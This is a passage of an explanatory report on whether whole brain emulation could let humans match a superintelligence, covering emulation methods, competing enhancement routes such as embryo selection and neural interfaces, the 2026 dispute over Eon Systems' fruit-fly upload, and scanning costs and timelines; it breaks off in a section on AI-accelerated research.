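# Whole brain emulation as a way for humans to match a superintelligence

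## What is whole brain emulation, and what would it mean for humans to match a superintelligence?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a brain's structure in detail and using the scan to build a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Emulating a human brain would produce an emulated person, a human mind that runs on a computer. Many writers call such people "uploads", and the economist Robin Hanson calls them "ems". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies.

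Emulation comes up in discussions of advanced AI because an operator can copy software, run it faster or give it a bigger machine, none of which is possible with a brain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that humans will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely if they are to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run.

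### From a brain to a program

The work divides into three steps, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scanning, interpretation and simulation.

The first step is to scan the brain. Technicians fix it chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses (the contacts through which one neuron influences another). Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and notes that it is destructive and that researchers carry it out after death.

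Researchers must then turn the map into a set of equations. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers can fill this gap with recordings from living brains, or try to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. They then represent each neuron with a mathematical model. A simple model adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, while a more elaborate one tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The emulation also needs rules for plasticity, the changes in neurons and connections by which a brain learns and remembers. Without these rules, an emulated person might be able to hold a conversation but not form a lasting memory of it.

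Finally, a computer runs the model, repeatedly updating the state of every neuron and connection in tiny steps of simulated time. The model needs a body and surroundings, virtual or robotic, to give it sensory input and carry out its actions. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected that an upload with no connection to the world would go mad, but thought crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living.

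Building an emulation doesn't require knowing how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding the program. The builders do need to understand the brain's small parts well. The brain must also have a property that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some scale, individual finer details stop mattering. Computers have this property, unlike turbulent fluids, so one computer can imitate another bit by bit while ignoring the electric currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

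### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation in 2008, though people often use the words as synonyms. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

Formally, let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. Inputs I change the state according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the state produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition rules out a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose output function G still gives the right outputs.

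Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. The brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, which can arise with only three neurons, so a tiny error in the starting state would grow until the model no longer matched the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated person would then have to make choices that the original could have made, even if the original would have chosen differently.

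Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An imitation is most likely to differ from the person in new situations, and dealing with a superintelligence would be one, because it would be unlike any earlier mind.

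Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale starts with a complete scan and parts list, followed by a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking. The next levels are a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then a model of one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. The top three criteria, which they consider poorly understood, are filling the person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person. An emulated person has to reach at least the level of the individual. A model that captures some of the brain's mechanisms for intelligence without reproducing a particular person is a partial brain emulation, and it could be useful to AI developers long before anyone can emulate a person.

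### How the idea developed

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if designing intelligence from scratch stayed hard while computers became as powerful as brains. He concluded that uploads would arrive first and that copying them would then transform the economy. If a single uploaded contract lawyer were willing to make copies, they could fill much of that profession, and wages there would fall towards the lowest that any such upload would accept.

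The first systematic treatment of the technical side was Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which came out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The workshop deliberately left out social consequences and personal identity, so the roadmap covers how one might build an emulation and has little on what emulated people could do for humanity.

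In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used emulation to argue that machines can reach human-level intelligence. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that humans will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation of it would be an AI. He also used emulation in asking what place humans could have in a world of superintelligent machines, which they might match by uploading.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes cities of brain emulations ("ems") who typically think a thousand times faster than humans, work most of the time and mostly exist as short-lived copies. He assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. This leaves his ems without a superintelligent rival, so the book gives no direct evidence on whether they could match one.

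### What there would be to match

Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a very similar definition, reproduced in the online study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither definition depends on what the intellect runs on, and the book lists emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

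Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on the relevant chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Its speedup is the number of seconds an emulated person experiences for each second in the outside world; at a speedup of 1,000, one calendar day would hold almost three years of experience. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. In an example from the notes, a person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

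On Bostrom's account, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually bring about the others, so all three can ultimately achieve the same things. If he is right, people who were merely fast or numerous might in time become better thinkers too, though the delay could matter a great deal if a rival already thought better than they did. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so running a mind faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. A person emulated at a million times normal speed would therefore be superintelligent in one of Bostrom's senses, but Chalmers would count them as a very fast human. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also raises the substantive question of whether more time to think can make up for a lack of better thoughts.

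Parity here means that humans, in whatever form, can understand, check, bargain with and if necessary resist a superintelligence as equals. These abilities do not all draw on the same strengths. Understanding a superintelligence would mean following its reasons for what it does or proposes. That depends most on quality of thought, since a mouse with a thousand years to think would presumably still not follow a human's reasons.

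Checking is easier in principle. A mathematician can verify a proof that she could never have found. Speed and numbers help a great deal with this, because many fast checkers can divide up a long argument or a large piece of software. But the checkers need to examine the work directly. If all their evidence comes through instruments that the superintelligence runs, careful checking helps much less.

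Besides intelligence, bargaining with a superintelligence requires having something it wants, being able to refuse, and being able to prepare in private. Resisting it requires being able to keep existing and acting against its wishes, which for an emulated person means continued access to computers and electricity. Whoever controls the hardware an emulated person runs on, the host, may therefore be able to block both bargaining and resistance, however clever that person is. Showing that emulation would make humans fast, numerous or even brilliant doesn't settle whether they could bargain with a superintelligence or resist it.

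### Emulation before a superintelligence, or from one

In Hanson's scenario, humans build emulations before any superintelligence exists. People design the scanners and software, test the results against animals and volunteers, and either own the computers or know which people do. Emulated people would then have time to build their own institutions and defences before a superintelligence appeared. They might become the first superintelligence through their speed or numbers.

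The other possibility is that a superintelligence arrives first and provides emulation to humans. Chalmers discusses this case when he considers people who die too early to be uploaded. They might preserve their brains at low temperature in the hope that an explosion in machine intelligence will produce the technology to upload them, or a superintelligent AI might reconstruct them from brain scans, video recordings, writings and other people's testimony. The diary example counts against reconstruction from writings alone, but Chalmers thinks richer records might do better, because knowledge of how human brains are built narrows down the possibilities. Either way, the recipients would have trouble finding out whether they had got an emulation or a very good simulation, since the superintelligence would know far more about the matter than they did. They would also depend on its being willing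 to help, and Chalmers remarks that our successors may not want to reconstruct everybody.

The experts who gave forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought it unclear whether anyone will ever create whole brain emulations. If emulations do come, the experts thought they would likely arrive in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), or both. They also noted that AI could speed up the work. AI systems well short of superintelligence could then do much of the science while humans still direct it, inspect the results and own the machines. For the purpose of matching a superintelligence, this case can be grouped with emulation that humans build themselves, because both depend on whether people can verify and control the emulation by the time they face a superintelligence, and AI help does not by itself prevent that.

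### Whether the emulation is the same person

Researchers expect the first usable scans to destroy the brain, so a person who is scanned may survive only if the emulation is the same person. Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If a scan left the original, Dave, alive, most people would regard the digital version as a copy, and it is hard to see why killing Dave should turn the copy into him. But if surgeons replaced 1 per cent of his brain each month with circuits that did the same job, it seems natural to say that Dave survives all hundred months, and hard to say at what faster pace he would stop surviving. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive scan. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, a closely related case, while 31 per cent accepted or leaned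 towards the view that the person dies. Others doubt that an emulation would be conscious at all. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects uploading as incoherent, on the ground that a system without a living metabolism would only mimic a conscious being. Asking the emulation would not help, because a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation will by definition still be enthusiastic, as one respondent observed in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival.

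This report assumes from here on that an emulation thinks and values as the person did. It leaves open whether the emulation is conscious or is the same person, because parity with a superintelligence concerns what emulated people can do and on whose behalf they do it. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly observe that emulating someone well enough to fill their social role does not seem to require any strong metaphysical assumption. This report's assumption is still generous, especially about values. Hanson expected early attempts to fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and an emulation with a subtler fault of that kind might reason well but care about different things from the person who was scanned.

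## Why is emulation said to scale further than other ways of raising human ability?

An emulated person would start with the same abilities as the original. The case for emulation as a way to keep up with machines therefore depends on what could happen once the mind no longer needs a living brain.

The skull limits a brain's size, the physical make-up of its fibres limits how fast its signals travel, and it controls only one body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that as mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their brain rhythms kept similar frequencies. This may be because muscle proteins differ little between mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within similar windows of time however large the brain is.

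Software doesn't have the limits of a biological brain, so an AI's abilities can grow as hardware improves, while a biological human's stay roughly the same. An emulated person would also be software, and could in principle improve in the same way. Enhancing a biological brain would help only until AI surpassed the most that such a brain could do.

Computers still have plenty of room to improve. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10^40 operations per second. We can't safely assume that the brain is anywhere near that limit. Even if humans and machines were level for a while, the next advance in hardware could put machines ahead.

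Some advocates want emulation mainly for this reason. *Substrate Independence 101*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, would favour biological ways of extending life if there were no self-improving AI. It supports gradual uploading only because humans may need it to keep up with such AI in speed of thought and general intelligence.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than any person: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

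Under isolation, humans have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Under inferiority, humans and machines share a world in which humans are the lesser party. He thinks this may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would make human lives much less significant. Inferiority might be more appealing if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer humans to be their peers. The remaining option is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

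Chalmers says people could match a superintelligence either by enhancing the brain or by emulating it and then enhancing the emulation. He thinks even those who began by enhancing the brain would probably have to leave it behind eventually. He gives no separate argument for this there, so the claim must rest on the contrast between brains and software. His choice of integration also depends partly on values, since someone content to live under benevolent machines would not need to leave the brain behind.

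An unenhanced emulated person would run on the same kind of hardware as the machines but still be less intelligent than they are. Chalmers calls this outcome inferiority, so emulation alone would not count as integration in his sense.

### Embryo selection and drugs

Whether people need to replace the biological brain depends on how far they could improve it. Embryo selection is the proposal with the most careful estimates. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic would read each embryo's genome, combine the small estimated effects of many genetic variants into one score, and implant the embryo that scored highest.

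Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could do for intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their results, reports that they simulated 10 million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos instead of a random one. The gain is roughly

gain = e(n) × r × s

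where e(n) is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and s is the standard deviation among siblings. For ten embryos e(n) is 1.54, and Shulman and Bostrom took s to be 7.5 points. Multiplying these gives 11.5 only if r is 1, so their figure is what a perfect genetic score would deliver. On the same assumptions the gain is about 4 points for the better of two embryos, 19 for the best of 100 and 24 for the best of 1,000. A hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

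Real scores are far from perfect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a self-published analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that using the best score then available to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. The estimate fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of real patients after allowing for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that fail during IVF. Later evidence suggests that the accuracy of such scores has a low limit. According to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, scores from 2022 explain 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, and the most such scores could explain is 14 per cent. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.22 and 0.37. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points, choosing the best of ten embryos would add roughly 2 to 4 points with the 2022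 scores and 4 to 6 points with the best possible scores.

The gain also goes to someone who does not exist yet. Sotala points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and then usually needs about two or three decades before doing productive work.

Iterated embryo selection could have much larger effects. Laboratories would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round of sperm and egg production might take six months or less. At six months each, a dozen rounds would take six years, followed by an ordinary childhood. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations (15 IQ points each) and gives the main obstacle as the difficulty of deriving sperm and eggs from stem cells. *New Paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,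 suggests that this might be the only enhancement besides emulation with effects large enough to change how the arrival of advanced AI goes.

The biological route might even improve quality of thought more than emulation, which copies the abilities a brain already has. *SRG 4*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, includes his suggestion that genetic technologies could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But people born through iterated selection would still have brains of fixed size and speed, and any further round of selection would benefit only the next generation. The two methods could be combined by later emulating someone born this way.

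Drugs are much less promising. According to the same notes, Bostrom doubted that they would do much, and Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, would not be surprised if the supplement creatine gave normal people an extra 3 IQ points. That gain would be a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a machine. It seems to offer a way round the brain's limits by connecting a person to hardware that keeps improving. The company Neuralink, for example, hopes to increase the bandwidth between humans and machines and achieve a symbiosis with AI. Jiang argues that such hopes rest on the mistaken assumption that people will express and absorb meaning faster in proportion to the interface's capacity.

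The main evidence against the assumption is that human behaviour carries little information. Zheng and Meister, whose survey Jiang draws on, estimated the rate at about 10 bits per second across tasks as different as typing, movement, perception and memory. Their measure counts only choices that change the outcome, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. A typist's rate is the number of characters typed per second multiplied by the unpredictability of each character in bits, so ten characters a second at one bit each would give 10 bits per second. The senses take in far more, about 10^9 bits per second.

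*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) gives higher figures, about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, and notes that the figure of 10 is contested. Even at 45 bits per second, a person would use almost none of the capacity of a link that can carry millions. An interface can still help by bypassing damaged nerves or slow muscles and by reducing errors, and some recent systems decode attempted speech at high rates. But the user has to form and confirm each thought, and the system has to distinguish words the user means to say from words the user is only reading, imagining or suppressing. Jiang repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a very advanced Neuralink may end up about as fast as making a phone call.

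These measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain. In that case, interfaces could do better than the estimates suggest, though they would still be reading neurons that run at their usual speed. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom had other doubts about interfaces because implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and other senses are already hard to beat for taking in information, and each brain stores concepts in its own way, so one person could not simply download another's knowledge.

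Emulation would speed up thought itself. At a speedup of 1,000, someone who makes 10 bits' worth of choices per second of experience would make 10,000 bits' worth per second of outside time. Their virtual body and surroundings would have to run just as fast, because human thought developed around a body with a particular timing. They would still think at 10 bits per second of their own experience, though, and an AI need not have that limit.

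### What emulation gives at once

Sotala lists the advantages that any mind running on a computer, whether an AI or an upload, might have over biological humans. Most of them depend to some degree on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. The table applies the list to an emulated person whose mind nobody has altered.

| Advantage in Sotala's list | What it requires | Would an unaltered emulated person have it? |
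|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Faster hardware | Yes |
| Copying | More hardware | Yes |
| Relief from fatigue and boredom | Restoring a rested copy, or editing the brain's state | Yes, by restoring a copy |
| Close cooperation | Shared goals, or minds without self-interest | Partly, among copies of a willing person |
| Better communication | Similar concepts, or direct exchange of thoughts | Partly, among copies |
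| More working memory and parallel thought | A mind able to use the extra capacity | No |
| Better algorithms and new mental modules | Understanding of how the mind works | No |
| Freedom from human biases | Rewriting habits of reasoning | No |
| Direct transfer of skills | Skills that can be separated from the rest of the mind | No |

The first two rows describe large advantages. Sotala calculates that a mind running only 10 per cent faster gains more than an extra month each year. Restoring a person from a rested copy relieves fatigue, but the person loses whatever they learned after the copy was made.

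### Whether hardware helps an emulated person as much as an AI

The argument that emulation scales further is strong when the alternatives are embryo selection, drugs and interfaces, which do not change the brain's size or speed. It is weaker when the alternative is AI, because an emulated person may gain less than an AI from the same extra hardware. Extra hardware can run a mind faster, run more copies of it, or support a larger mind, but an unaltered emulated person benefits only from speed and copies.

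Adding processors speeds up an emulation only up to a point. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, a program runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast on n processors as on one, where f is the fraction of the work that can be split between them. If f is 99 per cent, a thousand processors make the program run about 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it run more than 100 times faster. Most of the work of emulating a brain can probably be split up, so f should be very high, but emulating a particular person is a job of fixed size, so the limit still applies.

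Sotala notes that users of large computers often avoid this problem by taking on larger tasks. AI developers do so when they train bigger networks on bigger machines. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans and across species, so Sotala suggests that extra parallel capacity could make a mind more intelligent. An emulated person would get the same benefit only if someone enlarged the brain model in a way that improved its thinking.

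That requires the kind of understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Hanson expected that if people understood the brain poorly, they could not modify humans much, and humans would keep the same motivations and cognitive abilities whatever was added on the outside. Sotala also expects uploads to have more trouble modifying themselves than AIs will, since an AI's designers can make it easy to understand from the start. An AI might also need much less computing to do the same thinking, because its designers can use any method that works.

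Hanson also suggests that an emulated person might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At a speedup of 1,000, three hundred years of experience would take less than four months of real time, so faster hardware would only make the person reach that limit sooner.

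## Could a human brain be emulated before superintelligence arrives?

Researchers do not yet have everything they would need to emulate any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, a physician who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, counts finished connectomes for ten roundworms and two fruit flies. The first worm connectome dates from 1986, and the fruit fly's covers about 140,000 neurons. Researchers have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish in enough detail to see synapses, but in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that people were still correcting the software's tracing errors. No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. An American government programme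 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Researchers have made less progress in recording what neurons do. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues find that no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any organism at once. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can cover nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it blurs separate spikes together. The worm is hard to record despite its small size because it twists as it crawls. Schons notes that the best recordings cover about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. In mice, optical methods can sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times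 as many.

The shortage of recordings helps explain why nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, almost 40 years after its first connectome. Computing power was never the obstacle, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers lack the data to set each model neuron's adjustable numbers, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies this lack of data as the main barrier to better models. Several settings may fit even good recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

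The best datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. This took hundreds of attempts, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

Two models from 2024 show how far brain modelling has come. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built one from the fruit fly's full connectome, fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, and got activity that resembled recordings from real flies. The model reproduced feeding and grooming, but the group silenced most of the model brain to prevent interference, and it could not fly or learn. At Fudan University in China, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated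 the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of simulated time. It showed that computers can run a network of this size, but its wiring was mostly guessed.

### The fruit fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

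In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have gone much further. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, so that activity in the neurons produced actions. He reported "91% behavior accuracy" using a map of which neurons connect to which, the strength of each connection as judged by its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. In that model, a neuron fires when its running total of signals, which gradually leaks away, reaches a threshold.

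Going by this list, Eon had not copied a particular fly's mind. None of the four ingredients changes with experience, so the model could not learn, and its only chemical detail was whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. The connectome came from an existing research project and the neuron model from the Berkeley work on feeding. Eon's main contribution was to connect them to a body.

Critics focused on that step. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) asked how the brain model could control the body when there seemed to be no model of the fly's spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into movements. Eon then published a technical account explaining that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. The account drew sharper objections, and some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading conduct.

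*The digital sphinx* (2026) tested whether lifelike movement is good evidence that a brain model is right. The researchers deliberately built a biologically absurd model, pairing a worm's brain with a fly's body, and rewarded it for moving like a fly until it did so convincingly. One of the reviewers for the journal eLife described the paper's main aim as dispelling Eon's claims. The result means that a video of a simulated fly moving realistically can't show that Eon's brain model was right, though it doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

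Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, advised Eon privately and said his most important advice had been not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports this and adds that Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. The field has no standard tests, so a claim such as 91 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret.

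### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and researchers need to distinguish details about 15 nanometres across to identify its synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder, estimates in detail what this would take. The author relied mainly on the 2025 report and made heavy use of the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices. The estimates are therefore rough, but the scanning figures are easy to check.

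Suppose researchers image the brain in cubes 10 nanometres wide. There would be about 1.2 × 10^21 cubes, and a leading electron microscope can record up to 200 million a second. One microscope would need

1.2 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^8 per second) = 6 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 190,000 years.

A laboratory could divide the work among many microscopes, so the work is best measured in microscope-years. By the same calculation, scanning a mouse brain takes about 80 microscope-years. The memo describes a projected mouse scan of this size as if it had already happened.

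Expansion microscopy may be cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water to 16 to 24 times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with ordinary light. Fluorescent antibodies can then show which receptors and other proteins each synapse contains, which electron microscopy mostly misses. The present version takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Microscopes that illuminate tissue with a thin sheet of light are already 56 times faster, but their resolution is not yet high enough to trace every neuron.

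| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Approximate cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion | Shows little chemistry |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | 900,000 | No estimate in the memo | Slow imaging |
| Expansion microscopy with faster light-sheet optics | 16,000 | $4 billion | Nobody has combined the two at the required resolution |

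The $4 billion would buy enough microscopes to finish the scan in one year. Elsewhere djbinder estimates a cost of about $1 billion, which makes sense if the scan takes three to five years and uses about a quarter as many microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of these kinds a year, so a one-year scan would need a new industry to supply it. If technicians had to stain and image the tissue several times to identify enough proteins, the cost and the work would rise in proportion.

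Someone must also trace the neurons through the images. People checking a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, which would still leave almost 4 billion hours. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying a different approach, in which each neuron makes a unique combination of proteins that software can use as a barcode to match up pieces of the same cell. Schons says many experts expect tracing to need little human labour soon. Even so, he estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

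Money would not remove every risk. Because the scan destroys the brain, researchers could not rescan it for an important protein they had missed. They would need to test the whole process on at least one mouse, and probably several, before scanning a person.

### Why most models cannot learn

The rules that turn a connectome into a running model are harder to find for slow processes than for fast ones. Biophysicists have well-tested equations for how neurons respond to incoming signals over milliseconds. Many models also include how synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken over fractions of a second to a few seconds. Over minutes and hours, repeated activity causes longer-lasting changes in synapses, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones.

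Most brain models leave out these slower changes and keep the connections fixed. The leading model of a whole worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement this way but can't learn. The 2025 report's estimate of the computing power needed for a human brain, which the next section uses, also leaves out long-term plasticity. djbinder suggests that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer. Such an emulated person could not follow a long argument or remember a negotiation, so they could not help humans match a superintelligence.

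The slow changes are left out because they are hard to observe. To work out the rules, researchers would have to follow particular synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, in enough detail to see them change. Methods with that much detail work only on dead tissue and can image it only once. Researchers can study living neurons in a dish for longer, but they may not behave there as they do in a brain.

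Small errors in the plasticity rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and lack of sleep interferes with memory storage. All of these work through chemical processes inside cells, which most plasticity models do not represent. By comparison, people can often still think and speak after losing a good deal of brain tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore pass a short test but gradually come to learn, feel and judge differently from the person who was scanned.

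The human brain has roughly a hundred to a thousand types of neuron, and no one has worked out the complete rules by which even one type changes. One way to find these rules is to grow human neurons of each type, stimulate them in a controlled way, and measure their chemical state. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. Simulating the molecules in a synapse instead costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much per measurement with present methods. Most of this money should only need to be spent once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which their neurons change.

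Researchers also disagree about whether an emulation has to include details such as hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the direct electrical links between some neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling this in worms, zebrafish and flies, where scientists can gather almost all the relevant data from the same animal and find out which omissions make the model inaccurate. Scientists can't record every neuron in larger brains, and nobody yet knows how to reliably infer the unrecorded neurons' behaviour from their shape and molecules.

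### When a human emulation might be possible

Schons gives the most useful recent estimate, which depends on researchers first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He thinks a well-tested model of that size could exist in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might then follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until nearly the end of the century.

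His human budget is below his own $100 billion estimate for a connectome alone, so he must be assuming that costs will keep falling. The cost of reconstructing each neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, and the summary of the 2025 report projects about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $86 billion.

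Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will combine many brains' data to get enough data. Such a model might behave like a human without anybody's memories or personality, so it would not count as an emulated person.

In 2014 Anders Sandberg published a Monte Carlo model that estimates when emulation will become possible by running many simulations with random values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast scanning improves. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that his median date was 2064. The forecast predates most of the recent progress in tracing neurons, but its median falls well inside Schons's range.

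AI developers would probably need less time. The LessWrong memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which from 2026 means the early to middle 2030s. This is one person's guess, although researchers generally expect the first AGI to come from some route other than emulation. djbinder sees essentially no overlap between the dates for AGI and those for emulation. That slightly overstates the gap, since AGI in 2046 and a human emulation in 2048 would both fit the estimates, and small delays or advances could reverse their order. Anyone who expects AGI only in the second half of the century has a much better reason to think emulation could come first.

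### How much faster AI could make it

Emulation could still arrive after AGI but before superintelligence if AI systems sped up the research enough. Schons doubts the speedup would be large. Emulation depends on dozens of steps, many of which involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast those can go. Speeding up the analysis would help little if the next step still took weeks.

djbinder goes further and estimates the minimum time if AGI arrived tomorrow and AI systems did all the thinking perfectly. Three stages would remain.

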